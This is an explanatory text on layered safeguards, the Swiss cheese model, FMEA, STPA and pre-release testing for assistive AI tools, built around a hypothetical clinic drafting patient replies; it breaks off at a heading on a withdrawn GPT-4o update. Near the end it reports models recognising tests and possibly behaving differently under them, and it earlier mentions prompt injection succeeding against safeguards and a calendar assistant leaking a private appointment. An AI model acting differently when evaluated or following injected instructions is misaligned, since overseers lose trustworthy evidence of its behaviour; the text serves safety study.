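# Layered safeguards and human oversight in AI tools that assist people

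## What the layers are and what each is meant to stop

An assistive AI tool drafts, suggests or acts for a person who stays responsible for the result. Coding assistants propose lines that a programmer accepts or discards. Clinical note-writing tools turn a consultation into a note that a doctor signs. All these tools sometimes make errors, so developers and employers place several safeguards between the errors and the people they could hurt. Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Each safeguard is a layer that can stop a harmful error even if another layer has failed.

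Assistive tools commonly have four layers. Developer validation is testing by the people who build or configure the tool, both before release and after each change. The usage policy is the provider's or employer's written rules on what people may use the tool for and how. An automated output check is software that inspects an output or proposed action and then passes, repairs, blocks or escalates it. User review is a person's check of a particular output before it takes effect.

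### One draft, from request to consequence

A hypothetical clinic uses an assistant to draft replies to patients' messages. A supplier built the assistant and the clinic's IT staff configured it, so both count as its developer. The clinic's policy allows the assistant to draft replies about appointments, repeat prescriptions and medicines the patient already takes. Staff write the replies to urgent messages and to those about new symptoms or test results. A software check compares the medicines and doses in each draft with the patient's record and scans the patient's message for signs of an emergency. If a draft does not pass, the check sends the message to a clinician to answer from scratch, which is called a handoff. A clinician reads every draft that passes and approves, edits or rejects it, and no reply is sent without that approval.

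Suppose a patient writes that she forgot yesterday's blood pressure tablet and asks whether to take two today. During developer validation months earlier, the developers ran the assistant on sample messages and corrected whatever produced bad drafts. When her message arrives, the usage policy allows staff to use the assistant because the question concerns a medicine she already takes. The assistant then writes a draft that wrongly tells her to take two. The output check finds the right medicine and tablet strength but has no rule about doubled doses, so the draft passes and goes into a clinician's queue.

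Nobody has been harmed at this point, but the clinic has a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The hazard ends if the clinician spots the mistake. If the clinician approves the reply, the patient may take a double dose and faint, or she may happen to ask her pharmacist first.

Developer validation and the usage policy act before the draft exists and make errors rarer. The output check and the clinician's review act on the draft itself and catch errors the assistant has already made. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, drew the same division for medicine and industry. In *Human error* (2000), he splits error management into limiting the number of dangerous errors and, because that never wholly succeeds, building systems that tolerate the remaining errors and contain their effects. Better testing could have prevented the draft about the tablets,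 but it can't help the patient once the draft is in the queue. Review can still protect her, provided the clinician is attentive when reading this draft and every similar one afterwards.

The layers overlap somewhat. A usage policy mostly keeps unsuitable requests away from the tool, but the clinic's policy also includes the rule that a clinician must approve each reply, and the quality of that review depends partly on how well the rule is written.

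### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Nuclear engineers took the term "defence in depth" from the military. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traces it to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches to keep an enemy from breaking through the front. The NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* describes several independent and redundant layers that make up for human and mechanical failures, so that safety never depends on one layer alone, however robust. The NRC's examples include physical barriers and access controls, which help to prevent an accident, and emergency measures, which limit the damage if one happens.

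Most people now know the idea as a picture of sliced cheese. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the picture to an evening in 1987, when Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched an accident model on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes to represent an organisation's parts and its defences, and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, proposed the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, and in 2000 Reason published the version that became famous.

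In that version each slice is a defence and each hole is a weakness in it. An arrow through the holes marks the path from a hazard to the harm. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people or procedures. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A clinician's review, for example, may miss far more at the end of a double shift than at nine in the morning. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, because the next slice stops the error. Harm follows when holes in every slice line up for long enough to let the error through.

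Reason gives two origins for the holes, and holds that nearly all adverse events combine them. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures. They can lie unnoticed for years, but an organisation can look for them and repair them before anything goes wrong, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee. Each of the clinic's layers could have holes of both sorts, as these invented cases illustrate:

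| Layer | Active failure | Latent condition |
|---|---|---|
| Developer validation | A tester marks a wrong draft as acceptable | The sample messages include none about missed doses |
| Usage policy | A receptionist uses the assistant for a message about new chest pain | The rules predate a service that the clinic now offers |
| Automated output check | A technician switches the check off for an update and forgets to restart it | The check has no rule about doubled doses |
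| User review | A clinician approves a draft without opening the record | The rota leaves too little time for reading |

Four things have to go wrong for the patient with the blood pressure tablets to receive a wrong answer: the developers never tested for missed doses, the policy admits the question, the check lacks the rule, and the clinician overlooks the error. If any one of these had gone differently, she would have received a correct answer. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, describes each barrier's failure as necessary for the accident but not sufficient. An investigation that stops at the clinician has therefore found only one of several causes, and perhaps the one that the clinic can do least about.

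The picture is simple but easy to misread. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 professionals, most of them in health care quality, who said they knew the model well. Only 48% identified the arrow as the path from hazard to patient harm. Most (89%) saw that plugging a hole makes a system safer, but only 32% said the same of adding a slice. These results are more striking because the respondents had volunteered and so were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

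### What the picture leaves out

The standard objection to the Swiss cheese model is that drawing safeguards as separate slices can easily lead readers to think the holes in one are unrelated to the holes in the next. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, complains that the model assumes independent barriers. The glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives an example from surgery. Hospitals guard against operating on the wrong side of the body by labelling X-rays, having the surgeon sign the correct site when first meeting the patient, and checking the record and the mark again in the operating room. In an emergency, the surgeon may first meet the patient unconscious on the operating table, and a hurried technician may mislabel the X-ray. The emergency has then weakened all three protections, and AHRQ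 considers such cases distressingly common in health care.

Layers also change how people behave. Sidney Dekker, a long-standing critic of the model, describes in *Pure Reason* how hospitals tried to prevent medication errors by putting nurses in bright vests marked "do not disturb". The vests made interruptions more likely because colleagues could find the nurses more easily. A clinician who knows that software has already passed a draft may read it less closely, an instance of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. The developers may also test less thoroughly because they know that a clinician reads everything.

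Reason's defenders reply that the critics are criticising the simplest version of his diagram. Larouzee and Le Coze point to a 1993 version with a separate arrow for managers' decisions that damage the defences directly, without any error by front-line staff. Hopkins concedes that barriers are often not fully independent and that the failure of one sometimes makes the rest fail, but he does not consider this a flaw in the model.

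That reply defends Reason's theory better than it defends the everyday use of his picture, since most people see the plain slices. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and, through it, the results. An investigator who imagines four unrelated slices will look for four holes, and may never ask whether the same understaffed month led to both the thin testing and the hasty review. The picture is a sound guide to where safeguards might fail, but a poor basis for estimating how often they all fail together, because that depends on how far they share weaknesses.

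### The model in the International AI Safety Report

Defence in depth has since become a standard recommendation for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommended several "independent and overlapping" layers. It compared them with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut the risk of infection substantially even though none stops every infection. It also warned that defence in depth was unlikely to be enough on its own.

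The update of November 2025 includes a Swiss cheese diagram. In it Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), writing for the *International AI Safety Report*, set out four layers:

- training methods that limit undesired behaviour in the model itself
- safeguards at deployment, such as classifiers that detect harmful output
- monitoring after deployment, with tools such as watermarks that help to trace AI-generated content
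- the resilience of society, meaning its ability to resist harms, recover from them or adapt to them

According to the caption, current techniques are all flawed, but layering them can give much stronger protection. The January edition recommended layers such that, if one fails, the others "will still be effective", but the update uses the more cautious wording "may still succeed".

These layers cover the whole life of a general-purpose model and deal with malfunction as well as deliberate misuse, so they do not match the clinic's one for one. The clinic's output check falls under the deployment safeguards. None of the four layers is a person reviewing each output, though the update does mention developers who require users to confirm an AI agent's plan before it acts. The update cites developers' own reports, in which attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input still succeeded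 about half the time when they had ten attempts. It also cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several layers at once. Those figures do not apply to a clinic, where ordinary mistakes are a bigger concern than attackers. However, the update also finds important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, which matter for the clinic too.

Later documents take the same approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors, and lists human oversight among the safeguards at deployment. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience a separate pillar alongside risk assessment, system development and control, because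 the growing number of incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) supports using several layers rather than one good one because no single safety technique guarantees a high enough level of safety.

### Risk and error rates

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For the clinic, it covers the wrong replies that reach patients despite the testing, the policy, the check and the review, weighted by how badly those replies could hurt someone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies' safety frameworks commonly require either an analysis of residual risk or a structured safety argument once protective measures are in place.

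Two rates describe how well a layer sorts good outputs from bad. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the layer lets through. In an invented example, a coding assistant makes 400 suggestions, 40 of which contain a security flaw, and a scanner flags 30 of the flawed ones and misses 10. Its miss rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the layer blocks or flags. If the same scanner also flags 18 of the 360 sound suggestions, its false alarm rate is 18 out of 360, or 5%. Misses expose people to harm, while false alarms waste programmers' time and, if frequent, lead them to ignore the scanner.

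The scanner's miss rate is the share of flawed suggestions it passes, which here is 25%. Dividing the 10 missed flaws by all 400 suggestions gives 2.5%, but that figure mixes the quality of the scanner with the quality of the assistant. Suppose the developers improve the assistant until only 20 suggestions in 400 are flawed, and the scanner passes 5 of those. Half as many flaws now get through, but the miss rate is still 25%, because the improvement came from the layer that makes errors rarer and not from the scanner. In practice, the scanner's miss rate might even rise, if the flaws that survive better testing are also harder to spot.

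Counting the misses also requires a person or a better test to examine outputs that the scanner has already passed. The scanner's log records 48 flags and 352 passes, but not which 10 of those passes were flawed.

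## Listing the ways the tool can cause harm

A developer can test for an error or write a check for it only after somebody has thought of it. The clinic's output check passed the doubled dose because nobody had listed doubled doses as a possible error. Engineers therefore analyse a design before they choose its safeguards, and two of their methods suit assistive tools. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each step of a process can fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team starts from the harm it wants to prevent and works out how the people and software controlling the system could cause it.

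### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA begins with a list of steps, and drafting even one reply takes several. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a system that a large Dutch academic hospital tried in 2024. Software sorted each message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork) and chose the instructions for that category. It then added facts from the patient's chart, such as allergies and current medicines, and a language model wrote the draft. If the software picks the wrong category, the model gets the wrong instructions, and an outdated medicine list can cause errors in the draft however well the model writes. A team that treated "the AI writes a reply" as a single step could easily miss both failures.

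For each failure the team records the effect and gives three scores from 1 to 10. Severity rates how bad the effect would be, and occurrence rates how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection rates how easily the failure could escape notice, so a 10 means that almost nobody would catch it in time. Three rows for the clinic might look like this, with invented scores:

| Step | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
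|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the draft | Draft gives a wrong dose | Patient takes too much and collapses | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Model writes the draft | Draft omits the warning to take the tablet with food | Patient has a stomach ache | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
| Software attaches the draft to a record | Reply goes to the wrong patient | A stranger reads private details and may follow the advice | 7 | 2 | 8 | 112 |

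The wrong-patient failure scores 8 for detection because the draft is medically sound. A clinician who reads it for medical errors will find none and can easily skip the name at the top.

Teams traditionally multiply the three scores into a risk priority number (RPN) and deal with the highest numbers first. Here 9 × 2 × 5 and 3 × 6 × 5 both equal 90, so the clinic would give an overdose the same priority as a stomach ache. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. The trade magazine Quality Digest calls the multiplication mathematically invalid for this reason. Squaring every severity score would keep the failures in the same order of severity but change the products to 810 for the wrong dose, 784 for the wrong patient and 270 for the omitted warning. The wrong dose would move from joint last to first without any new information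 about it.

The scale is also cruder than it looks, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. Ties are therefore common, and *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality* lists these duplicates among the method's serious flaws.

Two failures received the same risk score in an FMEA of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool that outlines structures on a cancer patient's scan and drafts a radiotherapy plan for clinicians to review. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) scored staff not fully understanding their training material at 9 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 1 for detection, and a user importing an outdated plan at 6, 2 and 6. Multiplying each set of scores gives 72. The training failure is more severe and much more frequent,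 but its product is no higher because the team assumed somebody would almost always notice it. If they had scored its detection at 2, the product would have doubled to 144 and passed the study's high-risk threshold of 125.

The car industry's American and German standards groups dropped the RPN from their joint FMEA handbook in 2019. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* describes the replacement, a table that assigns one of three priority levels to each combination of scores without multiplying them. A small clinic could get much the same benefit by sorting its rows by severity and requiring a safeguard for anything that might kill or permanently injure a patient, regardless of the other two scores.

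Better arithmetic can't rescue a failure that the team never listed. Experts had already analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant twice, and had found 68 possible failures in one type of treatment and 290 in a wider study. For the new study, Nair and colleagues used four language models to suggest more. The models produced 190 candidates, of which the team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates. That left 79 new failures, and only three scored above 125:

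- a user skips the quality checks, believing that the software or a colleague has done them (360)
- everyone silently leaves the responsibility to someone else (256)
- nobody has the job of validating the outlines on the scan (192)

All three concern who does the checking. The earlier analyses included missed checks but attributed them to too much trust in the automated plan, and did not explicitly list unclear responsibility. Users at two South African centres thought the new failures were plausible but said their own division of duties made them less likely.

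The models gave much higher scores than the experts, with an average severity of 7.3 against 4.1 and an average RPN of 110 against 36. The study didn't check either set of scores against records of real failures, so it can't show which is more accurate. It does support using a language model to add to the list, provided that people who know the clinic then cut it down.

### System-theoretic process analysis

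Unclear responsibility is hard to capture in an FMEA, because every listed step may work while a necessary check never happens. STPA handles such cases by treating safety as a control problem. Nancy Leveson, the critic of the Swiss cheese model, developed the method, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a guide for people using it on real systems. Thomas (2020) gives four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could produce them.

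The clinic wants to prevent two losses: injury to a patient and disclosure of a patient's private information. Three hazards could lead to them:

- a patient has a reply that contains unsafe advice
- an urgent message is waiting and no clinician knows about it
- someone other than the patient can read the reply

Next, the team draws the control structure. A controller is any person or software that can change what another part of the system does, and it needs feedback to do this well. The clinic's diagram would have management at the top and the patients at the bottom. As a table, it looks like this:

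| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic management | Clinicians and IT staff | Sets the usage policy, the rota and reply-time targets | Average reply times, complaints |
| IT staff and supplier | Model and output check | Configure, update or switch off | Test results, error reports |
| Model | Text of the draft | Writes the draft | Patient's message, extracts from the record |
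| Output check | Drafts on their way to a clinician | Passes a draft or hands the message off | Draft, message, medicine list |
| Clinician | Replies to patients | Approves, edits or rejects a draft, or writes a reply | Drafts, full record, handoff queue |

The table already exposes one weakness. Management sees how fast replies go out on average, but not which messages are still waiting.

The team then tests each control action against the four kinds of unsafe control that Thomas (2013) lists. For a handoff by the output check, they might be:

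| Kind of unsafe control | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety requires the action and the controller does not take it | The check passes a draft with a doubled dose |
| The controller takes the action in an unsafe way | The check hands a message to a clinician who is on leave |
| The action comes too early or too late | The check runs only at night, so a morning message about chest pain waits all day |
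| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The handoff alert disappears after an hour, although nobody has replied |

Finally, the team looks for causes. Every controller acts on a model of the process it controls, called its process model, and accidents often occur when that model is wrong. For example, the alert might disappear after an hour because the programmers assumed that a clinician would always have replied by then. To address this cause, the team requires the alert to stay visible until a clinician replies.

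*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for finding such causes, partly because newcomers may get stuck and partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

### When every part does its job

Suppose a man writes to the clinic at ten to six on a Friday. He asks for a repeat prescription and mentions that his chest has felt tight on the stairs. The model drafts an accurate reply about the prescription. The output check finds a possible sign of an emergency, withholds the draft and hands the message off, as its developers intended.

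The clinician on duty has 40 messages left. Management wants as many same-day replies as possible, so it has told staff to clear the finished drafts first, because each takes a minute and a handoff takes ten. She follows the instruction, reviews every draft carefully and goes home when her shift ends. The man's message waits until Monday, and he has a heart attack on Saturday night.

An FMEA of the individual steps could easily record the handoff as a success. In STPA the failure is plain: the clinician's reply to an urgent message came too late. The causes lie in what people believed. The developers thought that a handoff meant prompt attention, while the clinician thought that patients with urgent symptoms would telephone. Management saw excellent reply times, and the patient assumed that someone was reading his message. A more accurate model or a stricter output check would not have helped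 him. The clinic needs different requirements, for instance:

- The output check must alert the duty clinician by phone within two minutes of finding a sign of an emergency.
- If nobody acknowledges the alert within ten minutes, the check must alert the out-of-hours service.
- The message page must tell patients, before they write, which symptoms need an emergency call.
- Management must receive a daily list of handoffs that nobody has answered.

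*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar problem with a calendar assistant. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and emails the colleagues involved, as it is meant to, but the email reveals the appointment.

To anticipate such cases, the researchers list everyone the assistant affects, what each person values, and what each could lose if the assistant failed them. The user values privacy and could have private information leaked, while the colleagues value timely news and could learn of a change too late. The assistant must therefore promptly notify everyone attending a meeting that it changes, and leave out private information unless the user agrees to share it. These requirements are in tension because every notice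 the assistant sends could leak private information.

Software can't enforce a rule like "leave private information out" until somebody defines what is private. Doshi and colleagues make an event's details private to anyone who isn't attending it, and forbid the email function from sending recipients anything that is private from them. Separate software would inspect each action before it took effect and block it, allow it or ask the user to confirm. In a formal model of the system, an automated search through every sequence of actions up to a set length found leaks without the rules and none with them. The researchers had not yet built the enforcement software for a real assistant, and their guarantee depends on correct privacy labels.

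### An STPA of an AI-assisted tool

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to their own tool, which drafts STPA analyses for safety engineers. They treated five parts as controllers: the language model, a layer of automated validators, a voting procedure that compares the output of several models, an export gate, and the engineer on call.

Most of the hazards they found are in the software around the model. The tool might fail to log a call to the model, or the model's version might change between runs without anyone noticing. Someone might tamper with the system description and so steer the analysis. The tool might also email a report that still contains validation errors. To prevent this, the export gate blocks the PDF and the email until the errors are gone or the engineer writes a justification, which the tool records. The gate never blocks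 the engineer's working files, because she needs them to fix the errors. The researchers derived eight governance principles from such hazards and tied them to specific pieces of code. Another 21 principles govern the content of the analyses.

The tool also shows how quickly an STPA grows. Its software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and kind of unsafe control, so the model can't skip one unnoticed. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself, it had 156 slots to fill, four for each of 39 control actions. It filled them all and marked none as inapplicable. That is a little suspicious, because stopping too soon, for example, hardly applies to an action that happens in an instant. An engineer still has to read every entry.

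The researchers tested whether the principles follow from the tool's design. They had models analyse a description of the tool and searched the results for wording that matched each principle. Two strong models together covered all eight governance principles and 18 of the other 21, while two weaker models covered three governance principles and 12 of the others. The strong pair again covered all eight governance principles for a code-review assistant whose description did not mention logging or fixed model versions.

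These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompts already contained all 29 principles and instructions to raise the hazards behind the governance principles. Runs without any principles in the prompt are more informative. In one of them, the weaker pair covered six of the eight governance principles, and it averaged 4.7 over three runs. Some of the hazards seem to follow from the design, but the perfect scores are weak evidence of how many do.

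A separate experiment used 20 requests that invited bad analyses, such as ones with invented safety standards. Adding the 21 content principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general list of principles about being helpful and harmless made almost no difference. No practising safety engineers scored the answers or the analyses, so the results depended on the researchers' own view of what is safe. Tetteh and colleagues also report that the full set of principles no longer gave the fullest coverage when they repeated an earlier test under fixed settings. They measured what the tool writes but have not tested whether engineers who use it build safer systems.

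### From failure modes to requirements

Yang and Ha (2026), in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, stayed closer to FMEA but did not use its scores. They studied Korean-language models that predict risk from counselling sessions and summarise the sessions for the record. They listed eight failure modes, based on the documentation, the code, gaps in the published results and a screening of 139 summaries.

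They applied one rule to all eight. If a failure could affect how staff recognise risk, frame a diagnosis, write the record, protect privacy or assign responsibility, the design needs a control. The control must stop automatic use of the output, force a documented human decision, or trigger monitoring or a governance review. Three of the eight show how this works:

| Failure mode | Potential harm | Minimum requirement |
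|---|---|---|
| Summary omits high-risk information | Staff miss signs of self-harm, violence or addiction | A high-risk keyword or missing risk section triggers a clinician's review, and the clinician records the decision |
| Automation bias | Clinicians trust fluent text too much | The system shows the output as a draft, and a clinician must confirm, edit or reject it |
| Accountability gap | Nobody clearly answers for an error | The institution names a clinical owner and keeps an audit trail, an incident procedure and a record of the model version |

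Analyzing the model alone would probably have identified only the omission. The other two were found by treating the reviewer and the institution as parts of the system that can fail.

Cautious rules can flag nearly everything. In the screening, they flagged 127 of the 139 summaries, or 91%. No clinician judged which flags were right, so these are not confirmed errors. The rules found medicalised wording in 76 summaries and missing keywords about self-harm or suicide in eight. If all flags looked alike, a clinician would have to read nearly every summary closely to find the dangerous ones. Severity scores would help here, even without any multiplication. Yang and Ha acknowledge that they have not tested the framework in practice, and that neither clinicians nor clients have tried it.

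### Risks that involve no bad draft

Some harm comes from the way an organisation changes around a tool. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) grew out of Assist, a general-purpose AI tool for communications staff across the UK government. It sorts these risks into six categories:

- quality assurance
- a mismatch between the tool and the task
- perceptions, emotions and signals to staff
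- workflow and organisation
- ethics
- loss of human contact and overreliance on technology

Each category comes with questions for the team, such as whether time pressure will keep people from checking outputs or whether managers might cut staff because they overestimate the tool. In one of the toolkit's scenarios, an employee hands all his easy tasks to AI, then finds that they had been a rest from the hard ones and ends up tired and less productive. The same could happen at the clinic. If the assistant makes simple messages quick, clinicians will spend most of the day on difficult ones and may have less attention left for the drafts in between.

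The Assist team interviewed and surveyed users and read a random sample of their anonymised prompts. Many people were using the tool to summarise documents and draft communications plans, so the team could ask whether it did those tasks well. The team thought of more than 100 hypothetical risks and cut them to 33 priorities by judging how likely and how severe each would be. One person is in charge of each category of risk, and the team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight to review the list. It has since dropped risks that did not materialise and added new ones. These changes matter more than the original 33 priorities because the first rankings were educated guesses.

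Government Communications also lists three things a reviewer needs: relevant expertise, enough time, and the authority to challenge an output. In the clinic's control structure, management must provide these, because a clinician can't give herself a longer shift or a shorter queue.

### Choosing a method

None of these studies ran both methods on the same tool, so any comparison rests mainly on how the methods work. FMEA suits a settled process with clear steps. Staff can learn it quickly, and when the supplier changes one step, the team can often revise a few rows instead of starting again. It still takes specialists' time, judging by the 290 failures in the radiotherapy study. It tends to miss harm that arises between steps when each step works. It also usually treats failures one at a time, a limitation that fault trees can partly address by showing how several failures combine.

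STPA is worth the extra effort when several people and programs share control, when the tool can act as well as draft, or when a missed error could kill someone. It is most useful before anyone has built the system, because new requirements are easy to add at that stage. It tends to miss whatever the team leaves off the diagram. If the clinic's team forgot to include management, they would probably blame the clinician for the late reply. STPA also doesn't estimate how often an unsafe action will happen, and the occurrence scores in an FMEA are too rough for that purpose. To estimate frequency, the clinic needs measured error rates and a method such as an event tree, which follows an error through each layer in turn.

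A clinic with little time could combine the methods. Staff could sketch the control structure in an afternoon, then use the toolkit's questions to look for people and pressures the sketch left out. They could apply the four kinds of unsafe control to the few actions that could seriously hurt a patient, such as approving a reply or handing off an urgent message. For everything else, they could use a plain FMEA sorted by severity. Every requirement should specify who must do what and how quickly, so that somebody can test it. For example, the clinic could write "the duty clinician must acknowledge an emergency alert within ten minutes" instead of "staff should respond promptly to urgent messages."

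## Testing the tool before release

Once the clinic has written its requirements, the developers check the tool against every one of them before anyone relies on it. This lets them correct errors that might otherwise put a patient in hospital.

### From intended use to test cases

Validation starts with a written statement of what the tool is for. The clinic's might read: "The assistant drafts replies to adult patients' messages about appointments, repeat prescriptions and medicines they already take. A clinician approves every reply." Each phrase limits what the developers have to test. If parents also write to the clinic about their children, the developers must either add such messages to the tests or keep those messages from reaching the assistant.

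The test cases come from the hazard analysis. Every failure that could seriously hurt a patient needs at least one test case, preferably in several wordings. To test for the doubled dose, testers could write as a patient who missed one tablet, one who missed three, and one who has already taken two and wants to know whether that matters. To test for the late handoff, they could mention a tight chest halfway through a request for a repeat prescription, then time how long a clinician takes to respond.

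These cases cover only the dangers somebody has listed. The developers also need a random sample of ordinary messages, which can reveal errors nobody thought of and show how often errors occur. They should report the results from the two sets separately, because the failure rate on a set full of missed doses bears little relation to the rate in a normal week.

Real patient messages contain private details, so developers need a safe place to test with them. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Johns Hopkins University that has no connection to the live record system. The researchers ran 6,941 real patient messages through a language model that sorted them, flagged urgent ones and drafted replies. Some drafts were long and generic and missed the patient's actual concern. The model also sometimes mistook a patient who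 mentioned a spouse for a carer writing on the patient's behalf. The researchers did not measure accuracy. Their software for masking private details also removed some medicine names, which may have made the drafts worse.

### Pass criteria

Developers should decide what counts as a pass before they see any results. A team that has spent months on a tool can find reasons to accept almost any score afterwards. The clinic might set these criteria, with invented numbers:

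- no draft in a sample of 3,000 ordinary messages could seriously injure a patient if a clinician sent it unchanged
- the output check hands off all 200 test messages that describe an emergency
- at most 3% of drafts contain a smaller factual error

The criteria have to measure harm directly. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a tool that advised clinicians in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found that the tool's treatment guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of them. They also found actively harmful advice in 7.8%, but a developer who tested only for agreement with guidelines would have passed the tool.

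If the tool fails a test, the developers will correct it and run the tests again. Passing the second run with the same messages mostly shows that they fixed those particular errors, so the final run needs messages that nobody used while adjusting the tool.

### The whole product and its users

The model is only one part of what the clinic will use. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* compared how three models of similar size edited hospital admission notes on identical equipment. The models differed substantially in how reliably they followed the required format and in how they edited the notes. The study recommends testing each candidate with the software, instructions, output format and hardware that the hospital plans to use.

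Testing the model alone misses faults in the software around it. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer service assistant that its developers test on simulated customers, running 100 conversations in under ten minutes. These tests showed that someone had set up a server without the component that reads the model's requests to other software. However, the developers replaced every function that changes a record with a stand-in that returns invented responses, so their tests can't show whether the real functions respond too slowly or change the wrong record. The clinic could test its own tool's real functions using fictitious patients in a copy of its record system, following each message from the patient's screen to the clinician's queue.

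Next, a few of the intended users try the tool in their own work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital that ran a one-month pilot with 28 physicians from nine specialties before opening its tool to everyone. Of these physicians, 64% used it daily. The study measured adoption, not clinical results, a common limitation of pilots. At the clinic, observers should also note which drafts the clinicians correct and which errors they overlook.

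The developers repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions or a data source changes. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* points out that a language model's output depends on its instructions, the surrounding context and technical settings, all of which can change quickly. For example, if the clinic's IT staff tell the assistant to write shorter replies, its drafts may omit the warning to take a tablet with food, even though the model is the same. After a small change, the developers can rerun the hazard cases and a modest sample of ordinary messages, but a new model needs the full set. They also have to record which version produced each result, as Gleason and colleagues did for their instructions.

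### What a clean test proves

Suppose the assistant passes every test. How often might it still write a dangerous draft? Let *p* be the true probability that a draft is dangerous. If the tests are independent, the probability that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below assumes an invented workload of 200 drafts a day:

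| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Dangerous drafts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 20 a day |
| 300 | about 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |

The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the results, and the true rate may be much lower. Still, 300 tests without a failure can't rule out two dangerous drafts a day. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise dangerous drafts.

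Tests are often less independent than they look. The 6,941 messages in the Johns Hopkins study came from 497 patients, about 14 each, and one patient's messages tend to concern the same illnesses and medicines. If a tool handled them all without a failure, that would be equivalent to somewhere between 497 and 6,941 independent tests, so the upper bound on its failure rate would be between 0.6% and 0.04%. Rewording 300 messages ten times each would likewise give fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

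The bound is valid only if the test messages are representative of those the assistant will receive. If 2% of the clinic's messages concern missed doses and the assistant gets half of those wrong, 1% of all its drafts are dangerous. But if the test includes no messages about missed doses, the assistant could pass 3,000 of them and the formula would give a bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Adding another 30,000 messages of the same sort would make the result look more precise without correcting the error.

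A clean score on a safety test does not rule out unsafe replies in real use. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, usually tests its models with prompts that have caused trouble before. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company, compares the results of those tests with real conversations. On extremist content, four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 all scored 0.0% unsafe in the tests. Over the same releases, the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, with a dip in between. To be reasonably confident that the rate was no higher than 4.6 per 100,000, the company would have needed about 65,000 representative tests with no unsafe replies.

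Tests can also be unrepresentative because they look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of runs on conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model seemed to recognise the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Messages that the clinic's staff invent will probably be tidier than the ones patients type on their phones, so real messages are better here too.

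### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

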